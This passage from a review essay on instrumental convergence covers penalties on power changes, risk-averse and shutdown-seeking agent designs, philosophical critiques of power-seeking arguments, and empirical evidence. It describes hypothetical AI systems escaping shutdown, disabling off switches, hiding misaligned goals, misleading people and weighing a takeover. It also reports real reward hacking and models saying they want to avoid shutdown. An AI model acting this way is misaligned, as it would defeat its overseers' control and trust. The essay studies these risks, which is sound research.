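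Changing the goal can also help. Goldstein and Robinson consider the goal of making exactly a thousand paperclips, which gives the agent a reason not to make extras, though it could still keep recounting them. A goal with a deadline, such as making them before 2024, may be even safer because nothing the agent does after the deadline can help achieve it. But an agent that is unsure of the date might keep going.

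If the paperclips have to keep existing, rather than just exist once, the agent has a reason to protect them from rust, thieves and anyone who wants to recycle them after it has made them. This gives it a much stronger reason to keep acting than a lingering doubt about whether it counted them correctly.

### Penalising changes in power

Since both kinds of goal can give an agent a reason to seek power, one response is to make the agent avoid changes in its own power, whatever its goal. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, attempts this. The designers give the agent its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary ones, R₁ to Rₙ, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward function, Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the agent could get by taking action a in state s and then doing as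 well as possible by that function. The penalty for an action compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s),

where Scale(s) is the sum of the values for doing nothing, so that the size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is.

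The idea is that most serious mistakes affect many goals at once. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, it becomes worse at making every product that needs the machine. A penalty for losing abilities could stop the robot from breaking the machine even if its designers never thought to mention machines.

The penalty also covers gaining abilities, though the reason is less obvious. Turner explains that an agent about to be switched off would have greater abilities if it escaped than if it did nothing. If the penalty covered only losses, it would not apply to escaping.

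Turner tested the method in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Each contained a side effect to avoid, and in four the agent also had a square to reach. The agent had 30 random auxiliary reward functions, though five were enough in one test. The full version passed in all five gridworlds, while versions with one part changed failed.

| What the agent should not do | Versions that failed |
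| --- | --- |
| Push a crate into a corner it can't get it out of | No penalty |
| Bump into a person | No penalty |
| Disable its off switch | No penalty; a penalty for losses only; comparison with the starting state; looking only one step ahead |
| Rescue a vase for a reward, then put it back to be destroyed | Comparison with never having acted at all |
| Stop a pallet that is on its way to a person | Comparison with the starting state |

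The version that looked one step ahead failed because disabling the switch now leaves the agent barely more able than doing nothing, if it can still disable the switch on the next step. In Turner's example, with a discount rate of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas comparing survival with actual shutdown would give 250. The full version fixes this by comparing the options after several further steps of doing nothing.

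The pallet test shows the difference between an avoidance goal and something more like a side constraint. When Turner penalised the agent for any difference from the starting state, it stepped in to stop the pallet, because the pallet's movement would change what the agent could do later. When he instead penalised it only for differences from what would have happened if it had done nothing at that moment, it let the pallet pass, because the pallet would have moved anyway.

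That second comparison has its own problem, which Turner discussed with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will smash a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a smashed vase. Closing the door changes that outcome, so the agent gets a penalty for preventing the damage it was about to cause. Turner said he didn't know of a clean solution.

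The method also works badly for an agent meant to guard against catastrophe. If a catastrophe is about to destroy everything the agent could use, preventing it leaves the agent able to do far more than if it had done nothing, so the formula penalises it heavily. Developers could outweigh the penalty with a large enough reward for preventing the catastrophe, but that reward might also outweigh the penalty for gathering power to do so.

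Turner's follow-up work applied the method to larger environments based on the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, where a single auxiliary goal was enough. But he told Filan that he had become less hopeful about using it on very capable systems. Companies would face pressure to set the caution level a little lower than their competitors. The method also doesn't ensure that training gives a system the intended goal. It can make an agent accept being switched off, but it does little to stop the agent from manipulating people unless doing so is a way of gaining power.

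*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses part of the problem by adjusting λ while the system is running, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also allows any scoring functions in place of the auxiliary values. The guarantee could be very useful for breakages and other frequent mistakes, but it is less reassuring about catastrophes, because a low long-run rate still allows one to happen.

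### Agents that would rather be paid

Developers could instead try to make power less attractive to a system, even if it turns out to be misaligned. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Such a system would choose $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble pays $50 on average. If its utility is the square root of the money, for example, the $40 has a utility of about 6.3 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5.

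The same reasoning applies to rebellion. Suppose a misaligned system has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If it valued resources in proportion to their quantity, people would have to offer it half the universe to get it to cooperate. If its utility were the square root of its resources, a quarter would be enough. If its utility diminished more sharply, as the fourth root, a sixteenth would be enough. Thornley and MacAskill think the necessary offer could be very small, and that a well-aligned system would be about as useful with this kind of risk aversion as without it.

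The proposal works only while rebellion is risky. With a 99% chance of success, a system with square-root utility would want 98% of the universe in exchange for not rebelling. Forethought accepts that the proposal won't restrain systems powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning, but expects it to help with the less powerful ones that come first. One reader objected that preventing rebellions would remove the early warning that failed ones might provide. The reply was that a system could instead provide compelling evidence of its misalignment in exchange for payment, without the damage a rebellion would do.

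Some critics argue that a risk-averse agent is just one that strongly wants to avoid bad outcomes, and that trying hard to avoid them leads it to seek power in the usual way. Defenders answer that such agents prefer a high chance of making a catastrophe less bad to a low chance of preventing it, and that this preference would usually favour cooperation.

This answer depends on outcomes coming in degrees. The guard has only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, so it prefers the option with the lower chance of catastrophe, whatever utilities you give them. Risk aversion about resources makes no difference, because the guard doesn't value resources for their own sake. Payment would help only if the guard could use the money to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The proposal therefore seems better suited to a system that wants to own things than to one that only wants to prevent a catastrophe.

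Training is another difficulty. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* (2026) points out that future systems may recognise fake gambles, so developers might have to train them on gambles with real resources. The stakes would presumably be small, and a system that is cautious with small sums may not be cautious when it has a chance to take over the world. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a sceptic wondered why developers who could reliably make a superintelligent system risk-averse couldn't give it better goals instead. Thornley and MacAskill claim only that the training has enough chance of working on such a system to be worth trying.

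### Agents that want to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI system the single final goal of being shut down. People would put obstacles in its way and remove them once it had done something useful. For instance, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer to open the safe in exchange for work. If the system learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, which would warn people about its new ability.

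Shutting down is an unusual achievement goal because the agent can't do anything after reaching it, whereas an agent that has made its paperclips can go on checking them. Any entrenchment therefore has to happen before shutdown. An agent might disempower people first because it worries that they would respond to a failed shutdown attempt by blocking it from ever trying again. Goldstein and Robinson think a straightforward attempt would usually be more reliable, since an attack would give people a reason to get in the agent's way. People could also respond to an attack by letting the agent shut down, which would achieve its only goal.

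What the agent thinks shutdown means matters a good deal. If it expects to come back on later, it may set up defences to protect itself while off. If training leads it to value the number of times it shuts down, it has a reason to make sure somebody keeps turning it back on. If it regards all copies of itself as the same agent, it might try to destroy every one of them, and perhaps the world with them. Never running again is an avoidance goal with no end date, so such an agent might also want to stop people from restarting it.

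In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) cautiously makes a similar proposal, with shutdown as the agent's primary goal and useful work as a secondary one. If pressing the shutdown button didn't really switch the agent off, it might gather resources to make sure the button had been pressed, or press it many times. An agent that has shutdown as its goal but can't shut down may also accumulate power, possibly to make shutdown possible. Conitzer therefore wants every dangerous ability to give the agent a quick way to shut down before it can use that ability for anything else.

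His design has an inner sandbox, meaning a restricted computing environment, inside a much stronger outer one. The shutdown button is between them. Conitzer shows that people would never create a dangerous system this way if four things were true:

- any dangerous set of abilities is above some lower level that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox;
- people test a system between those two levels before building anything stronger;
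- that system immediately escapes and presses the button;
- people then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions "rather strong". The last one looks especially doubtful, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has an incentive to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues argued against shutdown-seeking agents because they might manipulate people into switching them off. An agent might also behave as dangerously as possible to get switched off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people could respond to bad behaviour by shutting the agent down slowly, leaving it on but with too little computing power to cause trouble. The agent would then do better by working than by misbehaving. They see each failure as a chance to improve the obstacles to shutdown, which is reasonable as long as the failures are small.

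*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way the goal could go wrong. If training leads the agent to value steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself, the agent could have a reason to stay on indefinitely and keep taking such steps.

A design based on Thornley's work avoids giving the agent a preference for or against shutdown. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Given five steps, such an agent prefers collecting three coins to collecting two, but it has no preference between a five-step history and a two-step one. The training rewards it for choosing at random between the available lengths and for collecting as many coins as it can within the chosen length. In gridworlds, the agents learned to do both nearly perfectly.

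Thorstad compares Cullen and colleagues' reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you end up in jail, you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The flaw is that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the trained agent collects all the coins it can in any given length of time, but ignores the chance to collect more by making the time longer. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a high "safety tax", and points out that it has no upper limit, because the longer time could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss.

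Training an agent this way would reduce its usefulness especially sharply if its job were to guard people. Given a choice between protecting them for ten years and for a hundred, it would be as likely to choose ten as a hundred. If it chose ten, the yearly risk would return to 1% for the other ninety years.

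## Whether agents will pursue the power that would help them

The guard with the hundred-year job has a reason to seek power, but agents don't act on every reason they have. They may also care about other things, or decide that the attempt isn't worth it. Much of the recent criticism of instrumental convergence is about Bostrom's inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful to them.

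### Useful, pursued, pursued too far

Thorstad separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- goal realisation: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations;
- goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things;
- catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

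Bostrom's inference reaches only goal pursuit, but the argument from power-seeking needs catastrophic goal pursuit.

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He might compromise these values now and then, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large sum. Goal realisation concerns each goal separately, whereas an agent's actions depend on all its goals together.

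Whether an agent pursues power also depends on how much power is involved. Thorstad wants his salary every month, so he does pursue money in a modest way. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. This is partly because people expect to fail, but most also find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to rob a bank, but only because Omohundro gave it no goal except chess. Adding more goals wouldn't necessarily prevent the robbery, since a robot with goals in chess, draughts and backgammon would rob the bank just as readily. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because some of his goals count against robbery, so we need to know whether an AI system would have goals like that and how much weight it would give them.

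J. Dmitri Gallow's draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* similarly distinguishes between whether power would be useful to have and whether trying to get it would be rational. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but like Levinstein and Rushing's mathematician, he wouldn't give up the time it would take to become one. He warns that "the AI will be incentivised to get power" can be read either way. It is easier to establish that power would be useful, but to predict the AI's behaviour we need to know whether trying to get it would be rational.

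Some people reply that a superintelligent system could acquire resources at much lower cost than a person could. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the system's desires. If its only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources only delays the milk. That seems right for this goal but less so in general, because a more capable system would need less time to get resources and would be less likely to fail, which both matter for many goals.

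### Compared with what?

Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin asks in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* what "promotes" means here.

A natural definition of promoting a goal is making success more likely, which requires a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, yet it does for a job applicant who will get the job unless he pesters the department. Using whatever the agent would otherwise do as the baseline also excludes actions that should count. Suppose an email to either the chair or the dean guarantees the job, and the applicant would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then doesn't count as promoting his goal, because he would have got the job anyway.

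Comparing the chances before and after the action doesn't work either. In Sharadin's example, an academic has a 95% chance of getting tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He will probably publish regularly, so his chance starts at about 91%. Deciding to publish sporadically lowers it to 75%, so by this comparison publishing sporadically works against his goal, even though it is much better than not publishing.

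Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. For almost any goal Brett might have, cooking and eating people would serve it better than cooking and eating poison. This gives you a reason to fear Brett only if you expect him to face that choice.

Similarly, extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal, but AI systems will rarely have to choose between the two. People could even make sure of this by giving every system a basic income. It would be alarming if extreme resources were better than moderate ones for almost any goal, but Sharadin thinks this is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no more use to him than one dollar, and if he wants to be middle class, a million is worse.

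The gum example depends on the words "right now". An agent with an easy goal but no deadline and no other interests, such as Bostrom's agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, can still benefit from more resources.

Some goals, such as calculating the decimals of pi, are open-ended from the start, but Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are. He also distinguishes having extreme resources from trying to get them. Even if an agent could always use more, trying to get an extreme amount is harder than trying to get a moderate amount and can go wrong in worse ways, so the attempt might lower the agent's overall chances of achieving its goal. He therefore rejects goal realisation in the form that Bostrom needs, but accepts that resources are often useful.

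Sharadin also considers another account, in which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. Each grain of sand that an agent counts brings the world closer to one where it has counted the whole beach. Gaining one more dollar doesn't bring the world closer to one where Sharadin has his gum, so on this account gaining extreme resources rarely promotes a goal. But buying a plane ticket clearly helps you get to San Francisco, even though it doesn't bring you any closer to the city. Supporters of this account usually combine it with one based on probability, so they face the same question about what to compare.

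### Agents with random desires

We might be able to predict some of an AI system's choices without knowing anything about its goals. Gallow tests this by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Sia assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, based on how much she likes it. Gallow assumes we have no reason to expect her to like one world more than another, and that learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes the rest.

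On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing. But with three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to be the one Sia most prefers, and Gallow finds three biases of this kind.

Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, so it's usually close to the middle, while an action with a predictable result can be very good or very bad by her standards. The predictable action is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect is small in one of Gallow's illustrations, where three actions have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being the best. This tendency may not favour power, because Sia might find it hard to predict what she would do after making herself more intelligent.

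She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that she will choose between A and B tomorrow, and could change herself today so that she will choose A. If she already prefers A, the change makes no difference, and if she prefers B, it leads her to choose the option she likes less. Gallow describes one exception, an agent that wants only to press the left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing the left-hand button would make it want only to press the right-hand one, and pressing the right-hand button would make it want only to press the left-hand one. Changing its goal can help this agent achieve its current goal.

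The last bias is towards actions that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia is offered ten different prizes, one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she passes up the first prize nine times out of ten.

Gallow shows that this isn't a bias towards survival. In another game, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of Russian roulette, so random desires will usually lead her to play. He adds that something can become more likely and still be unlikely. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

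Gallow therefore accepts goal pursuit for only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals, and rejects it for survival, intelligence, technology and resources. His results undermine the prediction that Sia will seek power, but they don't show that she's safe. He proves that, in a one-off choice between four actions, an agent with random desires has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing each one. Few people would want to take that chance if one of the four actions were disastrous.

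A commenter on the draft objected that comparing plans in pairs misses the point of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent can spend its life making small changes to the world, or can first improve its technology and then make changes ten times as large. A given plan that starts by improving technology may be no more likely than not to beat a given plan that doesn't. Even so, nearly all the best plans could start by improving technology.

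A simple example shows how both could be true. Suppose you can walk to three almost identical pizzerias or drive to three very different restaurants. If your tastes are random, any one of the restaurants has an even chance of beating any one of the pizzerias. But because the pizzerias are so similar, about three times out of four your favourite of the six places will be one of the restaurants you can drive to.

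Gallow replied that he didn't know what would happen in the commenter's example. Better technology may make more plans available, which would make Sia more likely to choose it, but the results of those plans may be less predictable, which would make her less likely to. The commenter then suggested removing both effects by keeping the number of actions fixed and making everything predictable. The remaining question is whether an agent values similar outcomes similarly, as diners do with pizzerias. Gallow rules this out by assuming that one world's value gives no information about any other's, but it seems true of agents with most of the goals that people would want to give an AI system.

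### Power to block and power to bring about

Tarsney also assumes that an agent's goals are random, but he gets a more favourable result because he looks directly at what power would let the agent do. He describes an agent's position by the probabilities it could give to each possible outcome. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If one position lets the agent improve on everything it could do in the other, whatever it counts as an improvement, the agent is practically certain to choose the first, as long as it cares about anything.

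Staying alive usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a living agent can choose to do nothing and so get much the same results as if it were dead. Free information also gives it more power, because it can ignore the information. Money and computing power may do so too, though Tarsney says this takes more idealisation. He therefore accepts the goal realisation claim, and accepts the goal pursuit claim wherever one option gives clearly more power than another.

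His doubt is about how often that happens. Most real choices open some doors and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with random goals will do. His proof works for any number of outcomes, but it's easiest to see with ten. An agent can have one of two powers:

- the power to rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely;
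- the power to raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, which leaves the other nine with a chance of about 8% each.

| Agent's goal | Success if it can rule one out | Success if it can raise one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid one particular outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Reach one particular outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent with an avoidance goal chooses the power to rule out an outcome, and an agent with an achievement goal chooses the power to make one more likely. Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please", respectively. Both seek power, but they may seek it over different things, so you can't tell which kind of power an agent will seek without knowing something about its goal.

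This problem disappears if the agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power gives both agents in the table a 100% chance of success, and nearly absolute power gives them almost that. Tarsney thinks that most expected-utility maximisers would find such power tempting unless they already expected things to go very well or seeking it had very serious downsides. In a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful people have to deal with others and seeking power is risky, he thinks we may learn little from convergence.

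Even if an AI system had absolute power, people could have power too. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People and AI systems probably won't be so accommodating, and when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent can gain power only if others lose some. Tarsney leaves the question of when seeking power means disempowering others to future work.

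Tarsney also sets aside agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so it wouldn't change the overall tendency. But developers do know something about their agents' goals, and they can try to train in the dislike. Tarsney says it is unclear how hard it will be to do this reliably.

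### How badly misaligned?

Defenders of the argument from power-seeking can argue, without assuming random goals, that people will deploy many misaligned systems and that misaligned systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment, and thinks it depends on using "misaligned" in two different senses.

A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, and it wouldn't be surprising if people deployed systems with faults that small. But such a system has no obvious reason to take over the world. According to Thorstad, it would want to do that only if it cared far too little about people losing control, or cared so much about something else that it would accept their losing control to get it. So he asks why we should expect misalignment to be that bad.

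One reason is that developers may reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. In one real case on a smaller scale, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them.

Another reason is that a goal that works in training may fail elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Bad goals may also be hard to detect, because neural networks are hard to interpret and a system with the goal of disempowering people would have a reason to hide that goal.

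Thorstad accepts that all of this can happen to some degree. He objects that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires, and that many examples involve very simple systems. The cancer story assumes that a superintelligent system would receive its goal as a crude formula and follow it literally. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

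The GPT-4o example shows only that a model can recognise what people would object to. Defenders already expect a superintelligent system to know this, but worry that it won't care. A chat about an imaginary situation is also weak evidence about what a system would do if it had the opportunity. Thorstad's more general point is stronger. Evidence that training often gets goals slightly wrong isn't evidence that it gets them catastrophically wrong, and defenders need a further argument to connect the two. Thorstad claims that the leading arguments for catastrophic goal pursuit fail, not that he has proved it false.

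### Optimisation by the system

Defenders of the power-seeking argument say that it could hold even though developers reward AI systems for being helpful and not for seizing power. They worry about the optimisation that a system applies to the world, not the optimisation that people apply to the system. A chess program can find a queen sacrifice by searching for ways to win, even if nobody rewarded it for sacrificing its queen in that position. In the same way, a system that searches a wide range of plans for the one most likely to succeed could find a plan that involves seizing power, even if it had never done anything like that in training.

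This is a good reply to the claim that a system can only do what training has directly rewarded. But it assumes that the system chooses plans by how likely they are to succeed, and that no other consideration is strong enough to rule out the dangerous ones.

Some defenders of the argument that AI systems will seek power think they can avoid assumptions about how those systems choose. In Rob Bensinger's 2023 version, you pick a plan at random, favouring shorter ones, from all the plans that would succeed in some hugely ambitious project, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, and that the danger is therefore in the task itself, whoever wrote the plan.

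Bensinger claims that most plans for achieving a certain hard goal are dangerous. Turner, who proved many of the theorems about power-seeking, now argues that this isn't instrumental convergence, which is about goals rather than plans. He calls it "success-conditioned convergence", and argues that both kinds of convergence need assumptions about the AI's psychology, by which he means anything that affects how it chooses what to do.

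He compares this to standing in a long hallway with a room of apples at one end and a room of bananas at the other. The doors are one-way and he has only a few minutes, so he can't eat both, however he thinks, but the building doesn't determine which room he enters. Similarly, the world determines how much less likely a project is to succeed if an AI system sticks to safe plans, but whether the system accepts the lower chance depends on the system.

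If a task had no safe plan, as in Turner's example of torturing everyone forever, the danger would come from the task itself. If safe plans were easy to find, any danger would come from the system that chooses the plan. Most ambitious projects are probably somewhere in between. Modelling the choice of plan as random, with short plans favoured, already makes an assumption about the system's psychology, since a system that hates lying would choose a different plan from one that hates people.

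Turner argues that we can't conclude that an agent will pursue power just because power would be useful to it. We also need to know something about the agent. He still allows that training a system hard for success may, by default, produce one that chooses dangerous plans, partly because there are so many such plans.

### When going rogue is worth it

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He now lists conditions that an AI system would have to meet before it "went rogue" in the usual way, by seeking, as a means to something else, power that people didn't intend it to have.

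Some of the conditions concern agency. The system still needs agentic planning and strategic awareness, but planning also has to drive its behaviour in the case at hand. The system has to consider going rogue, and it has to stick to its plan long enough to complete it.

To pursue power, a system has to care at least a little about the consequences of its actions, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish some code might benefit from hacking into more computers, but it doesn't have time.

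Carlsmith thinks AI development is heading by default towards systems that meet these conditions, or something close to them, because a good AI employee would meet most of them. He is less sure about the time horizon. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about the unlimited future. But helping a company grow for five years requires some patience, and a system could also end up with a longer horizon than anyone intended. For example, developers who train a system to be harmless might get one that also wants to minimise harm in the distant future, which is an avoidance goal with no end date.

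The remaining condition is that going rogue has to be the system's best option overall. Carlsmith explains this with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system to steal $10 million. Her decision depends on her chance of success and on four attitudes:

- satisfaction: how much she likes her best honest option, which is to keep doing her job;
- ambition: how much she wants $10 million, given that she would be on the run;
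- inhibition: how much she minds the lying and stealing;
- failure aversion: how much she wants to avoid outcomes such as getting caught.

Some made-up numbers show how these fit together. Suppose that her job is worth 50 to her, and the money is worth 100, but the lying and stealing cost her 20, so that success is worth 80. If failure is worth 0, stealing is better than working when her chance of success is above 62.5%. If failure means prison, and she values that at −100, the theft is worth it only if

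80p − 100(1 − p) > 50,

where p is her chance of success, so p has to be above 83%. If a pay rise then makes her job worth 75, p has to be above 97%.

People can prevent power-seeking by changing a system's goals or its options, and Carlsmith thinks the debate has concentrated too much on extreme versions of each. We make crime difficult and teach children that it's wrong, but we don't make every crime impossible or trust our neighbours with unlimited power. Sharadin's basic income would fit this approach because it improves a system's best honest option.

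Carlsmith then uses this framework to explain why the classic argument seemed so strong. Its proponents usually imagined a system that could take over the world very easily, in many different ways. Such a system is almost certain to succeed, so the risk of failure gives it little reason to hold back. Its inhibitions also matter less, because it can probably find a route that doesn't violate them. If it has a rule against lying, for example, it may find a way to mislead people that it doesn't count as lying. Its choice then depends on whether taking over would achieve its goals at least slightly better, and even a weak form of goal realisation suggests that this is true of many systems.

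This is a serious answer to the bank-robbery example. Thorstad objects to robbery, but he would presumably accept the money if he could get it honestly and without effort. A very powerful system might be able to gain control of the world in the same way. But his other point still holds, because most people wouldn't want to rule the world even if it were easy. Similarly, a system that cares enough about people staying in control would gain nothing by taking control from them by any means.

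Even a system with no such concern might not want the kind of takeover that is available. In an example from an earlier version of the framework, you might like to be handed a peaceful kingdom, but not want one that you would first have to destroy with nuclear weapons. Or suppose you care about spending the next week with your family and about making one paperclip. Taking over the world would let you check the paperclip very thoroughly, but if it meant a month away from home, you would probably stay and accept a little doubt about the paperclip. To avoid such cases, defenders have to assume that the system is even more powerful, enough to take over without giving up anything else it wants.

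Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a single superintelligent system could be that powerful, especially if AI improves very quickly, though he thinks people may well be able to avoid this. He expects a broader situation, which he calls "global vulnerability", to be much harder to avoid. In that situation, people stay in control only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because people actively restrict the systems' options.

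The guard is a useful test case because it has no inhibitions and wants only to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of avoiding one for a century is 99% if the guard takes over, but 37% if it tries and fails, because people would then switch it off. If its only alternative is to do nothing, which also leaves a 37% chance, any prospect of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If people have already given it enough resources to reach 90% without taking over, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 86%. Moderate resources would therefore deter this guard from a risky takeover, but not from one that was nearly certain to succeed.

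## What trained systems have shown

Until recently, most of the power-seeking agents in this debate were hypothetical. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) looked for real ones by reviewing the literature, collecting examples in a database and interviewing six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI. She found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. None of the six researchers was a sceptic, so they would probably have mentioned a clear example if they had known of one.

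Hadshar did find strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly written goals, which they can do without needing power. OpenAI, for instance, trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race but went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points. In 2019, a healthcare system that used predicted costs as a stand-in for illness rated Black patients as less sick than equally ill White patients, because unequal access to care had lowered their costs.

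The behaviour closest to power-seeking came from some agents in toy environments and from some language models that, when asked, said they wanted resources or wanted to avoid shutdown. Larger models were more likely to say this. But Hadshar pointed out that a model may say such things only because its training data contains similar text.

Victoria Krakovna, the Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the result about training-compatible goals, was one of Hadshar's sources. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she said that current systems weren't goal-directed enough to show power-seeking, and that goal-directedness might not come naturally to language models. She also thought it was hard to distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one whose learned habits happen to lead to it. The lack of examples didn't reassure her much. Conceptual arguments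 made up about 60% of her case for worrying, and she gave around a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 15 years.

Krakovna's distinction between goals and habits matters for all the later evidence. One way to tell them apart is Shah's test of changing the situation, such as the rules of noughts and crosses, and seeing whether the system adapts. Telling an achievement goal from an avoidance goal requires a different change, such as letting the system finish its task and then seeing whether it still resists being switched off.

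### How hard models try

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second as a lack of goal-directedness. Rohin Shah was one of them. Their measure is

(actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score).

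Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model could reach 17 cm if it used all its abilities, and it actually reaches 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1/2. Ngo's chess beginner, who tries hard and loses, could still score 1.

Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's full ability by testing it on each part of a task separately, then simulating how well it would do if it performed each part as well in the full task as it had alone. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task and three, four or five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked with an unreliable ruler. In another, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. In a harder version, the model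 had to carry out its plan while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or interrupted it with a Wikipedia extract.

No model was fully goal-directed in the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

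These models often didn't check twice, unlike Bostrom's agent, which counts its 32 paperclips for ever because one more check might help. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage careful measurement, so the lack of checking doesn't show that the models had only weak goals. The tests also measure effort only towards the goal in the prompt, and can't detect any other goal the model may have.

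The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks and in a further test of rebuilding a tower that kept falling down, which suggests that the measure picks up a fairly stable trait. However, all the tasks set achievement goals, so the results don't show whether a model would be as goal-directed when it had to prevent something. The models tested are also well behind current ones. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies.

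### A map and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid, one move at a time. They used 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and gave the model ten attempts at each.

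On open grids, all of the model's moves were among the best available, but on the most maze-like grids, only 67% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. A model that had merely learned to favour one direction would have done worse on some of these versions.

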